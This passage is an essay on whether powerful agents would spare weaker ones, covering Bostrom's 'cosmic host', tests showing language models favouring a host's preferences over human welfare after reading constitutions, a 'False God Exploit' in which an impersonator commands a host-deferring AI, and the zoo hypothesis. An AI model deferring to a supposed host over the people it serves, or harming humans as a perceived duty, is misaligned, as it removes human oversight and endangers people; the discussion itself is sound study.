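If *q* and *d* are both one hundredth, the left side is one ten-thousandth. That is more than 200,000 times the share of the Sun's output that Earth receives, so an agent enclosing the Sun would have a strong reason to leave Earth its light, but not enough reason to give up a thousandth of its resources. An agent that follows causal decision theory treats *d* as zero, so it never has this reason.

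Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* applies this reasoning to superintelligences. A newly built one calculates that it is almost certainly not the oldest in the universe, and that an older one would defeat it. It simulates the older one to negotiate with it, and learns that the older one had the same fear when it was new.

The older brother asks it to imagine two star systems a thousand light years apart, with civilisations at about the same stage. Each sees the other as it was a thousand years ago, so a superintelligence that arises in one system can't tell whether it is the first or whether the other system has since produced one that hasn't arrived yet. Since neither knows which of them is stronger, both do best to adopt the same policy, under which the stronger one protects the other's values as long as this isn't too inconvenient. Each exchanges a 50 per cent chance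 of annihilation for near-certain survival. Under a more modest agreement, the stronger one would leave the weaker one undisturbed in its own star system.

One reader of the story objected that this bargain appeals only to agents with diminishing returns, who value each extra star less than the last. In the table, 100 units of resources are at stake and each agent is equally likely to be the stronger. The last column shows value as the square root of the amount, one simple form of diminishing returns.

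| Stronger agent's share / weaker agent's share | Average value if every unit counts equally | Average value with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 (no bargain) | 50 | 5.0 |
| 99 / 1 | 50 | 5.5 |
| 90 / 10 | 50 | 6.3 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 7.1 |

An agent that values every unit equally gains nothing from any of these bargains, and it loses from them if it thinks it has even a 51 per cent chance of being the stronger. It might still accept one to avoid a destructive war, but the port has no weapons that would make a war destructive.

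So far, the bargain covers only superintelligences. The older brother then demands that the newcomer also spare any living civilisation that might build one, because the newcomer would never have existed if someone had destroyed its own makers. The older brother threatens to destroy any superintelligence that hasn't made this promise. Another reader replied that an AI thinking about the demand already exists, so nothing it does can prevent its own creation. Such an AI could make peace with existing AIs and still conquer every civilisation that hadn't built one yet, much as firms in a cartel cooperate to keep out new competitors.

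The older brother's defence is a thought experiment known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if the man will pay on arrival. Once in town, the man gains nothing by paying. But if the driver can read his intentions and sees that he would refuse to pay, the driver will leave him in the desert. So it can be useful to be someone who keeps such promises. The example is less persuasive when nobody has read the promiser's intentions, as with a superintelligence that wakes alone.

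### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) builds on these motives to argue more broadly for humility. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever powerful beings there are whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, owners of simulations or gods.

Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. If the universe is infinite or extremely large, it probably contains many advanced civilisations, even if there are none in the part we can see. Some theories in physics imply that there are many other universes, and many religions teach that there is a god. Humans might also create a member of the host.

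The members might have nothing in common, or they might develop shared norms. Their values could converge as they matured, perhaps because they all had AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves. Members that met could negotiate, and those that never met could predict one another's choices and adjust their own. Even enemies might want common rules, just as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

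A newcomer has a prudential reason to respect these norms if its fate may depend on how well it follows them. Bostrom also gives moral reasons. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a duty to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. A new immigrant may have a duty to obey a slightly harmful law even if nobody would catch them breaking it. And if there are moral facts, beings who know far more than we do about nearly everything else probably know more about those too. Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should become a good "cosmic citizen" that cooperates with the host and doesn't insist on getting its way.

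The moral reasons depend on how the host got its authority. The passengers on the train are roughly equals, and an immigrant can look up the law. If one member of the host could impose its wishes on everyone else, the rules would look more like domination in Pettit's sense than like shared norms. A newcomer would still have a prudential reason to obey them, but a much weaker moral one.

The host may hold back too. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees this choice, but they may decline because that would be overbearing or would disrespect the child's autonomy. Like Walzer's Swedes with their chemical, the parents have the technical means to get what they want. Their restraint comes from respect for the child, not from fear of anyone stronger. A simulator might leave us alone for similar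 reasons, or because interfering would defeat the purpose of the simulation. Some believers likewise say that God leaves people room for free will.

Bostrom also suggests that the host may want humans to build superintelligence, and may dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never build it. A superintelligence aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. That would reassure the host, but not the people who depended on the machine, since they couldn't check whether it had understood the host correctly or whether the host existed.

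### What has to be true for the argument to work

The host's norms can guide a strong agent only if at least five things are true. Advanced minds must be rational in roughly the way decision theorists assume. Some of them must be able to coordinate across enormous distances. They must care what happens far away, their preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a newcomer must be able to discover those preferences. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then about 33 per cent. If each has a 60 per cent chance instead, it is about 8 per cent.

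Stronger agents may not care what a weaker one does. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković have proposed that advanced civilisations might stay dormant for a very long time, until the universe is colder and they can compute more efficiently. In the meantime, they might defend their resources but have little interest in how the observer treats a port.

The host may also reward conduct that is bad for the weak. Bostrom considers the possibility that most failures to align AI produce machines with the same goal. If the host consisted mainly of such machines, it might prefer our AI to be misaligned as well, because our AI would then share their goal. An agent that obeyed this host could get rid of us and believe it was doing its moral duty.

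Agents' decisions may not be correlated if their minds differ too much. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution does not tend to produce human-like intelligence. Octopuses, for example, are clever and good at handling objects but have never built a telescope. Minds with very different histories might not use the same decision theory, or any recognisable one, and *d* would then be close to zero. Strong agents might still resemble each other more than the species that built them do, because they all face the same physics and many of the same engineering problems. We can't check this, because humans are the only technological species we know of.

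Humans are one example of a fairly strong agent that might soon meet a stronger one. Many people now expect superintelligence within their lifetimes, but the prospect has apparently done little so far to improve the treatment of farmed chickens. This is only weak evidence, since most people have never heard the argument that it should, but it suggests that an agent has to think quite deliberately about its own future weakness before it changes its behaviour.

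### How language models respond to the argument

The LessWrong post *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* describes early tests of whether belief in a cosmic host can change language models' choices. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, which means cooperating with distant agents because their choices correlate with one's own. The tests used 30 moral dilemmas that language models had written in the style of science fiction, fantasy and Indigenous myth. In each, a model chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's preferences.

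The models first answered without special instructions, then again after reading a "constitution", a document about how a superintelligence should behave. The experimenter started from 37 clauses based on an early constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. According to *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's web page, six simulated delegates proposed amendments. Five represented human ethical traditions, such as Kantian and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the host. Their proposals were then combined into two versions, one giving a 10 per cent probability that the host exists and the other 90 per cent.

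| Model | Change in how often it chose the host's option, with the 90 per cent version |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Up 17 percentage points, from 18 to 35 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Up 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Up 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Up 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Up 3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | Down |

Google's Gemini models moved the most. Gemini 3 Pro moved 15 points the other way after reading the 10 per cent version. Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare less often after reading the 90 per cent version, but it mostly chose reducing suffering instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 already tended to put suffering first.

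The experimenter also tried a constitution that left out aliens and simulations and kept only the advice to choose policies that would work well if similar agents adopted them too. This shifted Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 26, more than the version about the host did. The models may therefore have responded to the decision theory and not just to the cosmic setting. But this constitution also left out a rule that prioritized preventing severe suffering, and that rule may have made the earlier shifts smaller.

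These are small tests. Most models gave 90 answers, three to each dilemma, so a change of 3 points is about three answers. The models also had nothing at stake, and choosing an option in a story is very different from giving up resources. In a separate conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy instructed to be slightly more sympathetic to the host had largely given in to the critic within about 24 turns. Gemini warned that deference to a host would create a weakness, the "False God Exploit". Presumably anyone who could pass as the host could give orders to an AI that had learned to obey the host.

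In the dilemmas, following the host and protecting human welfare were separate options, so a model that took the host more seriously often became less protective of people. A strong agent that fears a stronger one will treat weaker beings well only if it also believes the stronger one wants it to.

### Protection from harm or from interference

If the argument does work, what the observer owes the port depends on what the observer would want from a stronger agent. Nearly any agent would want not to be destroyed, because it could hardly pursue its goals afterwards. Agents with very different goals could therefore all accept a rule against destroying weaker beings when sparing them requires little sacrifice.

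They would agree less about being left alone. The observer might be grateful if someone repaired a fault in its machinery that it couldn't detect, as the people of the port would be for a cure, but it would probably object if someone rewrote its goals. Haley's worry about the Golden Rule also applies here, since an observer that liked solitude might conclude that the people of the port did too, and do nothing about the plague.

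Alexander's older brother does demand strict non-interference. The newcomer must send no signals or probes to any world that has or might develop a sentient species, and it must hide any large engineering works nearby. The older brother demands this because it doesn't want anyone to influence the values it will have when it is built, which could happen if its makers founded a religion after watching nearby stars go out. That reason counts against contact, but much less against secretly killing a bacterium that causes a disease. It even supports a rescue if the disease would otherwise kill everyone, because an extinct civilisation can't build an AI.

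The parents in Bostrom's example may refuse to use a serum to choose their child's career, but their reasons for refusing would not stop them from vaccinating the child against measles.

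## Would many advanced civilisations keep to one rule of non-interference?

Alexander's older brother expects other superintelligences to leave young civilisations alone because they all reason as it does. Civilisations that think differently would have to agree on a non-interference rule and then get everyone to keep it. Since the 1970s, astronomers have discussed whether civilisations could do this, because such a rule might explain why nobody seems to have visited Earth or sent us a message.

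### Why the silence is puzzling

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked some colleagues "Where is everybody?" The puzzle behind his question is now called the Fermi paradox. The astronomer Michael Hart stated it more precisely in 1975. Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* (2020) explains that he called the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth "Fact A" and argued that most people who dismiss it underestimate how much time there has been.

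Hart calculated that colonists travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about two million if each colony paused before launching its own ships, according to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*. In a simulation by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman, described in Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012), settlers spread through the galaxy in less than 50 million years even though no ship exceeds 1 per cent of the speed of light.

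Crawford (2026) puts the average age of the galaxy's rocky planets at about 7 billion years in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*. If technology takes about as long to appear elsewhere as it did here, the average technological species appeared 2.5 billion years before us, which is long enough for Hair and Hedman's settlers to cross the galaxy fifty times.

### The zoo hypothesis and its variants

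The astronomer John Ball suggested in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and has set us aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". In another version, the science fiction writer and scientist David Brin thought the watchers might be waiting for us to mature, which Crawford suggests calling a nursery. In Ball's laboratory version, they are experimenting on us. IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis* quotes Ball as calling it "morbid and grotesque". He also thought it lay outside science because it makes no predictions and undermines its own premises. If someone has arranged what we observe, our observations are a poor guide to what is out there.

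In Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis (1987), civilisations agree to forbid contact with us, for their own sake as well as ours. The zoo hypothesis might involve only one civilisation, which could leave us alone without consulting anybody. If several civilisations are within reach of Earth, however, they need a treaty or some other common rule.

### One dissenter is enough

A shared rule of non-interference is fragile because one message or one ship can break it. If several civilisations were watching the port, a single trader could end two centuries of secrecy by landing with a crate of medicine.

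Suppose *N* independent groups can reach Earth, and each has the same small chance of breaking the rule in any year. The rule has an even chance of lasting *T* years if that yearly chance is about

0.69 / (*N* × *T*)

| Groups within reach | How long the rule must last | Yearly chance of a breach by each group that gives even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 years | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 1 in 1.4 million |
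| 10 | 1 billion years | 1 in 14 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 billion years | 1 in 1.4 trillion |

A group may be much smaller than a civilisation. A single missionary got past India's ban on visits to North Sentinel.

Some explanations of the silence ignore this diversity and rely on a motive that every civilisation would have to share, though nothing obliges them to. Jason Wright and colleagues named this mistake the "monocultural fallacy". Stapledon had noticed the problem in *Star Maker*, where different kinds of beings have different policies for the galaxy. Earth's neighbours also change, because stars drift past one another as they orbit the galaxy's centre. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) points out that a rule protecting Earth would therefore have to hold almost everywhere.

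The fallacy doesn't affect explanations that rely on physics. If interstellar travel were impossible, it would be impossible for everyone, whatever they wanted.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg add that selection favours groups willing to expand, which come to dominate however rare they are at first. Suppose a hundred civilisations start with one star system each. Ninety-nine stay at home, and the other doubles its holdings every million years. After 20 million years, the expanding civilisation has about a million systems, which is nearly every inhabited system in the galaxy.

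Expansion may also take little energy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that sending a 10-kilogram robotic probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about half a day's output from a large power station. Probes that built more probes could spread across the galaxy in roughly 10 million years. Ivliev thinks this would be so useful for exploring and for keeping backups of life and knowledge that at least some civilisations would do it. To explain the silence, Ivliev suggests that no old, stable civilisation with this ability arose close enough to reach us.

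But a group can expand without disturbing anyone. If one system in a million has life, a group that avoids them all gives up a millionth of its territory, which is too little to put it at a serious disadvantage. The argument therefore supports the claim that someone should have arrived by now better than the claim that they would have interfered. A group that avoided life would still have to control its frontier settlers, who might be thousands of light years from whoever made the rule.

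### Could the first civilisation set the rule?

A shared rule would be easier to explain if it came from a single source. Hair (2011) proposed in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* that later civilisations might all follow the lead of the first. This resembles Ronald Bracewell's earlier suggestion that one civilisation might reach the whole galaxy before any other.

Hair simulated when civilisations appear, assuming that their arrival times follow a bell curve. Few fall at the early end of such a curve, so the first civilisation often appears long before the second, while later ones appear closer together. Even in a crowded galaxy, the first few gaps were as long as geological epochs. With a head start of 100 million years, the first civilisation could reach the second's planet long before anyone there had evolved. If it banned interference, Hair thought the ban might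 outlast it, as a tradition each civilisation taught to the next.

The simulation shows that the first civilisation might have had time to do this, but not that it would have wanted to. One that wanted to take every planet for itself would have had just as much time.

Duncan Forgan objected that Hair had left out distance. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, reused Hair's arrival times but scattered between 100 and 10,000 civilisations at random around a ring, 23,000 to 29,000 light years from the galaxy's centre. In this model, one civilisation can shape the next only if its signals arrive before the newcomer can build a radio telescope. Forgan measured this with

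*H* = (*c* × *t*)² − *d*²

where *t* is the time between the two arrivals, *d* is the distance between them and *c* is the speed of light. If a second civilisation appears 20,000 years after the first and 30,000 light years away, *H* is negative. It will have had 10,000 years to form its own views about contact before it hears from anyone.

Forgan found that *H* was often negative, so the chain of influence kept breaking. It also broke in all 30 runs of a more detailed simulation of the galaxy, even in a version with few civilisations and gaps of up to about 300 million years.

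However, the published values of *H* look far too small. Forgan measured distance in kiloparsecs, each about 3,260 light years. In those units, a gap of 50 million years should make *H* more than 200 million, but the paper gives about 2,000, as if light moved several hundred times too slowly. The table shows a rough recalculation of the simple ring model at the correct speed of light, using the widest spread of arrival times, a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years. A link is broken if one civilisation's influence reaches the next too late.

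| Civilisations | Broken links if influence travels at the speed of light | Broken links if it travels by ship at 1 per cent of that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Usually none | About 6 |
| 1,000 | About 6 | Nearly half |
| 10,000 | About 600 | Nearly all |

So Forgan's conclusion holds for a crowded galaxy but probably not for a sparse one, where broadcasts could spread a custom to everybody. Enforcement is harder, because a broadcast can't stop a ship. Ships or machines have to be there already, and in a crowded galaxy they would usually come too late. As Forgan acknowledged, a broken link also matters less if an older civilisation is still around to influence the newcomer.

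### Several cliques instead of one club

Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, next counted how many separate groups would form among civilisations with limited lifetimes, placed in a wider and thicker ring. The first civilisation to arrive leads a group, and others join if they hear from the leader before they are technologically mature and while both still exist. The earliest civilisation left out then starts another group, and this repeats until every civilisation belongs to one. Forgan ran each version of the model 30 times.

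When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average, the number of groups depended on how close together the civilisations arose. If their arrival times had a standard deviation of 1 million years, more than 1,000 civilisations formed about three groups. If it was 100 million years, nearly every civilisation was on its own until there were more than 300. This reverses Hair's result. A long gap gives the first civilisation time to prepare, but a civilisation that lasts only 100,000 years will be gone before there is anyone to influence.

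A single club therefore requires civilisations that last a long time and arise at nearly the same time. The paper is inconsistent about how long they must last. With 500 civilisations, the average lifetime must exceed about 250,000 years according to the results, much more than a million according to the conclusion, and several million according to the abstract. Forgan thought it unlikely that so many civilisations would arise so close together in time, because that would probably take an event that reset the development of life across the whole galaxy. Even gamma-ray bursts, which some astronomers have proposed as such an event, would sterilise only part of it.

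The model includes only direct contact with a group's leader, so it leaves out the inherited tradition that Hair had in mind. A rule could in principle pass through a hundred civilisations that never met the first. But each would have to teach it accurately to the next, and Forgan notes that a group's customs may change as new members join. Separate groups might also merge later, or the strongest might impose its own rule on the rest. Forgan concludes that if a galaxy-wide ban on contact exists, somebody probably imposed it by political or military means.

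Enforcing such a ban would be a larger version of Mill's intervention to enforce non-intervention. It would protect the weakest societies from everyone except the enforcer, which would dominate both them and the civilisations it policed. If nobody can enforce a ban, Earth might still lie in the territory of a group that opposes contact, but a neighbouring group could ignore the first group's wishes.

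### "The zoo hypothesis or nothing"

Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in 2024 that the choice may be "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", meaning that either technological species are common and hiding from us or they have always been very rare.

Crawford's 2026 paper supports this with an example. Suppose one such species appears in the galaxy each year and lasts for a thousand years. Only about a thousand would exist now, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, so it would not be surprising that we had heard nothing. But about ten billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, or roughly one for every ten stars. If even a few of those had taken over Earth for their own purposes, we would not be here. So if they were that common, something must have kept them away.

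Crawford doesn't think the zoo hypothesis is a good explanation for why we see no other civilisations, because so many species would have to follow the same rule. That objection is strong if the galaxy is full of hidden civilisations, but weaker if it has had only three or four long-lived ones, which might manage to agree. Crawford leans towards there being no others, probably because a biological step such as the origin of life or the evolution of intelligence is difficult.

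A rule of non-interference is much easier to keep if it applies for only a short time, as the table of breaches shows. The astrophysicist Amri Wandel suggests that extraterrestrials may be interested mainly in technological societies, so they would have had to hide from us for only a few thousand years, or perhaps a few hundred. But such a recent rule doesn't explain why nobody settled here during the billions of years before it applied.

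### Visitors before there was anyone to hide from

In *Why SETI Will Fail*, the astronomer Ben Zuckerman (2019) bases an objection on those earlier years. He argues that any technological civilisation will soon build space telescopes that can recognise a living planet by its atmosphere. Millions of Sun-like stars have passed within a few hundred light years of us since Earth's oxygen became detectable. A curious civilisation around one of them would have sent a ship to investigate, since radio can't reveal much about trees or dinosaurs.

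Zuckerman thinks the visitors would then have stayed, as the Polynesians who found Hawaii did. They would have had no reason to hide from lizards and flowers. By the time humans appeared, the visitors would have been living openly all over the solar system, and it would have been too late to set up a zoo.

This is a serious problem for a zoo whose only purpose is to protect societies like ours. It is less serious for Ball's wilderness area, since people protect gorillas and coral reefs that will never develop technology. An agent that wanted to see what evolution would produce without help would also have had a reason from the start to keep its distance. But such visitors would have needed to protect only Earth, and could have mined the asteroids openly for a billion years. If they also left the asteroids alone, or removed the traces of mining, they were planning for observers who did not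 yet exist.

### Looking for what a quarantine can't stop

*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2011) separates versions of the zoo hypothesis that we can test from versions that we can't. Advanced beings determined to hide might even surround us with a false sky, so no search could prove them absent. But we can look for small, unconcealed probes that we may have overlooked.

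So far we have hardly looked. Suppose a region is as likely as not to contain a probe, and people have searched a share *f* of it in enough detail to find one. If they found nothing, the chance that the region is empty is

1 / (2 − *f*)

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu estimated that people had searched at most half of the Moon's surface closely enough to spot an object 1 to 10 metres across. The search therefore raised the chance that the Moon held no probes from 50 per cent to at most about two-thirds. For the asteroid belt, the fraction searched was a thousandth or less, so the chance had barely risen above 50 per cent.

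Deliberate hiding also has limits. In Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024), the novelist James Cambias argues that a civilisation capable of large interstellar operations can't conceal its home system. Its machines give off waste heat, for example, which astronomers already search for. Cambias also finds the policy itself arrogant because it denies the watched species any choice.

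Crawford's paper discusses a subtler kind of evidence, which Alexey Arkhipov first suggested in the 1990s. A species that works in space produces debris, as humans have in only about 70 years. Some of it becomes specks about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which the pressure of starlight can push into interstellar space. Over billions of years, a few might drift into the solar system and settle in the Moon's soil, where we could look for unusual alloys. Civilisations that can keep ships and signals from reaching Earth may be unable to block this dust.

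Finding such a speck would be strong evidence against "nothing", but it wouldn't show that anyone was protecting us or had practised restraint. The dust could come from a civilisation that died out before Earth formed and never left its own planetary system. If researchers sifted enough soil, knew how long the specks survive in it, and still found none, that would suggest that spacefaring species have been few.

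*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015) proposes using ordinary television and radio stations to invite any watchers to reply. This would be cheap, and it would add little risk because those stations already broadcast into space. A reply would settle whether anyone is watching. We would learn almost nothing from silence, because an invitation may not persuade watchers who have kept quiet for thousands of years to answer.

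### Perhaps they are unremarkable

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, calls the zoo hypothesis extreme and prefers a more mundane explanation. Corbet assumes that the galaxy has a modest number of civilisations whose technology levels off somewhat above ours. They never enclose stars or run powerful beacons, because they can't or see no point in it. They may send out robotic probes but eventually stop, partly because they fear what the probes might become and partly because they get bored.

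For a rough estimate, Corbet supposes that there are 100,000 civilisations and that each loses interest after meeting 100 others. A civilisation whose probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light would reach that point after nearly two million years, having explored about 0.1 per cent of the galaxy.

If 100,000 civilisations each explored 0.1 per cent of the galaxy, an average star would lie within the range of about a hundred of them. The silence therefore still needs an explanation in this version, such as probes too small for us to notice or explorers who don't find Earth worth a visit. Corbet suggests that explorers wouldn't find Earth worth a visit, since a civilisation that has already met many others at its own level would find ours even less interesting. The proposal also comes close to the monocultural fallacy, because every civilisation has to get bored or frightened before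 it covers much of the galaxy. Corbet admits that this may be the proposal's weakest point.

If Corbet is right, the silence comes from inability and indifference rather than restraint for our sake, so it doesn't require civilisations to have agreed on anything.

### What the silence can show about restraint

The silence is good evidence against advanced agents living nearby and making no effort to hide. It does little to distinguish between the other explanations. In the table, four explanations start out equally likely, and the chances of silence under each are invented.

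| Explanation | Probability at the start | Chance of silence if it is true | Probability given the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there | 25% | 100% | 33% |
| They can't reach us or don't bother | 25% | 95% | 32% |
| They are hiding | 25% | 100% | 33% |
| They are nearby and not hiding | 25% | 5% | 2% |

The first three explanations remain almost as evenly matched as before. Anyone who thinks one is much more likely than the others must have other reasons, such as the difficulty of getting so many groups to agree, which makes hiding less likely. If advanced civilisations are hiding, they may still mean us harm, like Wells's Martians.

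Signs of extra effort, such as the observer fetching ore from a distant planet, would be better evidence of restraint. For example, astronomers might find mines and power stations around hundreds of nearby lifeless stars, but none around any star with a living planet.
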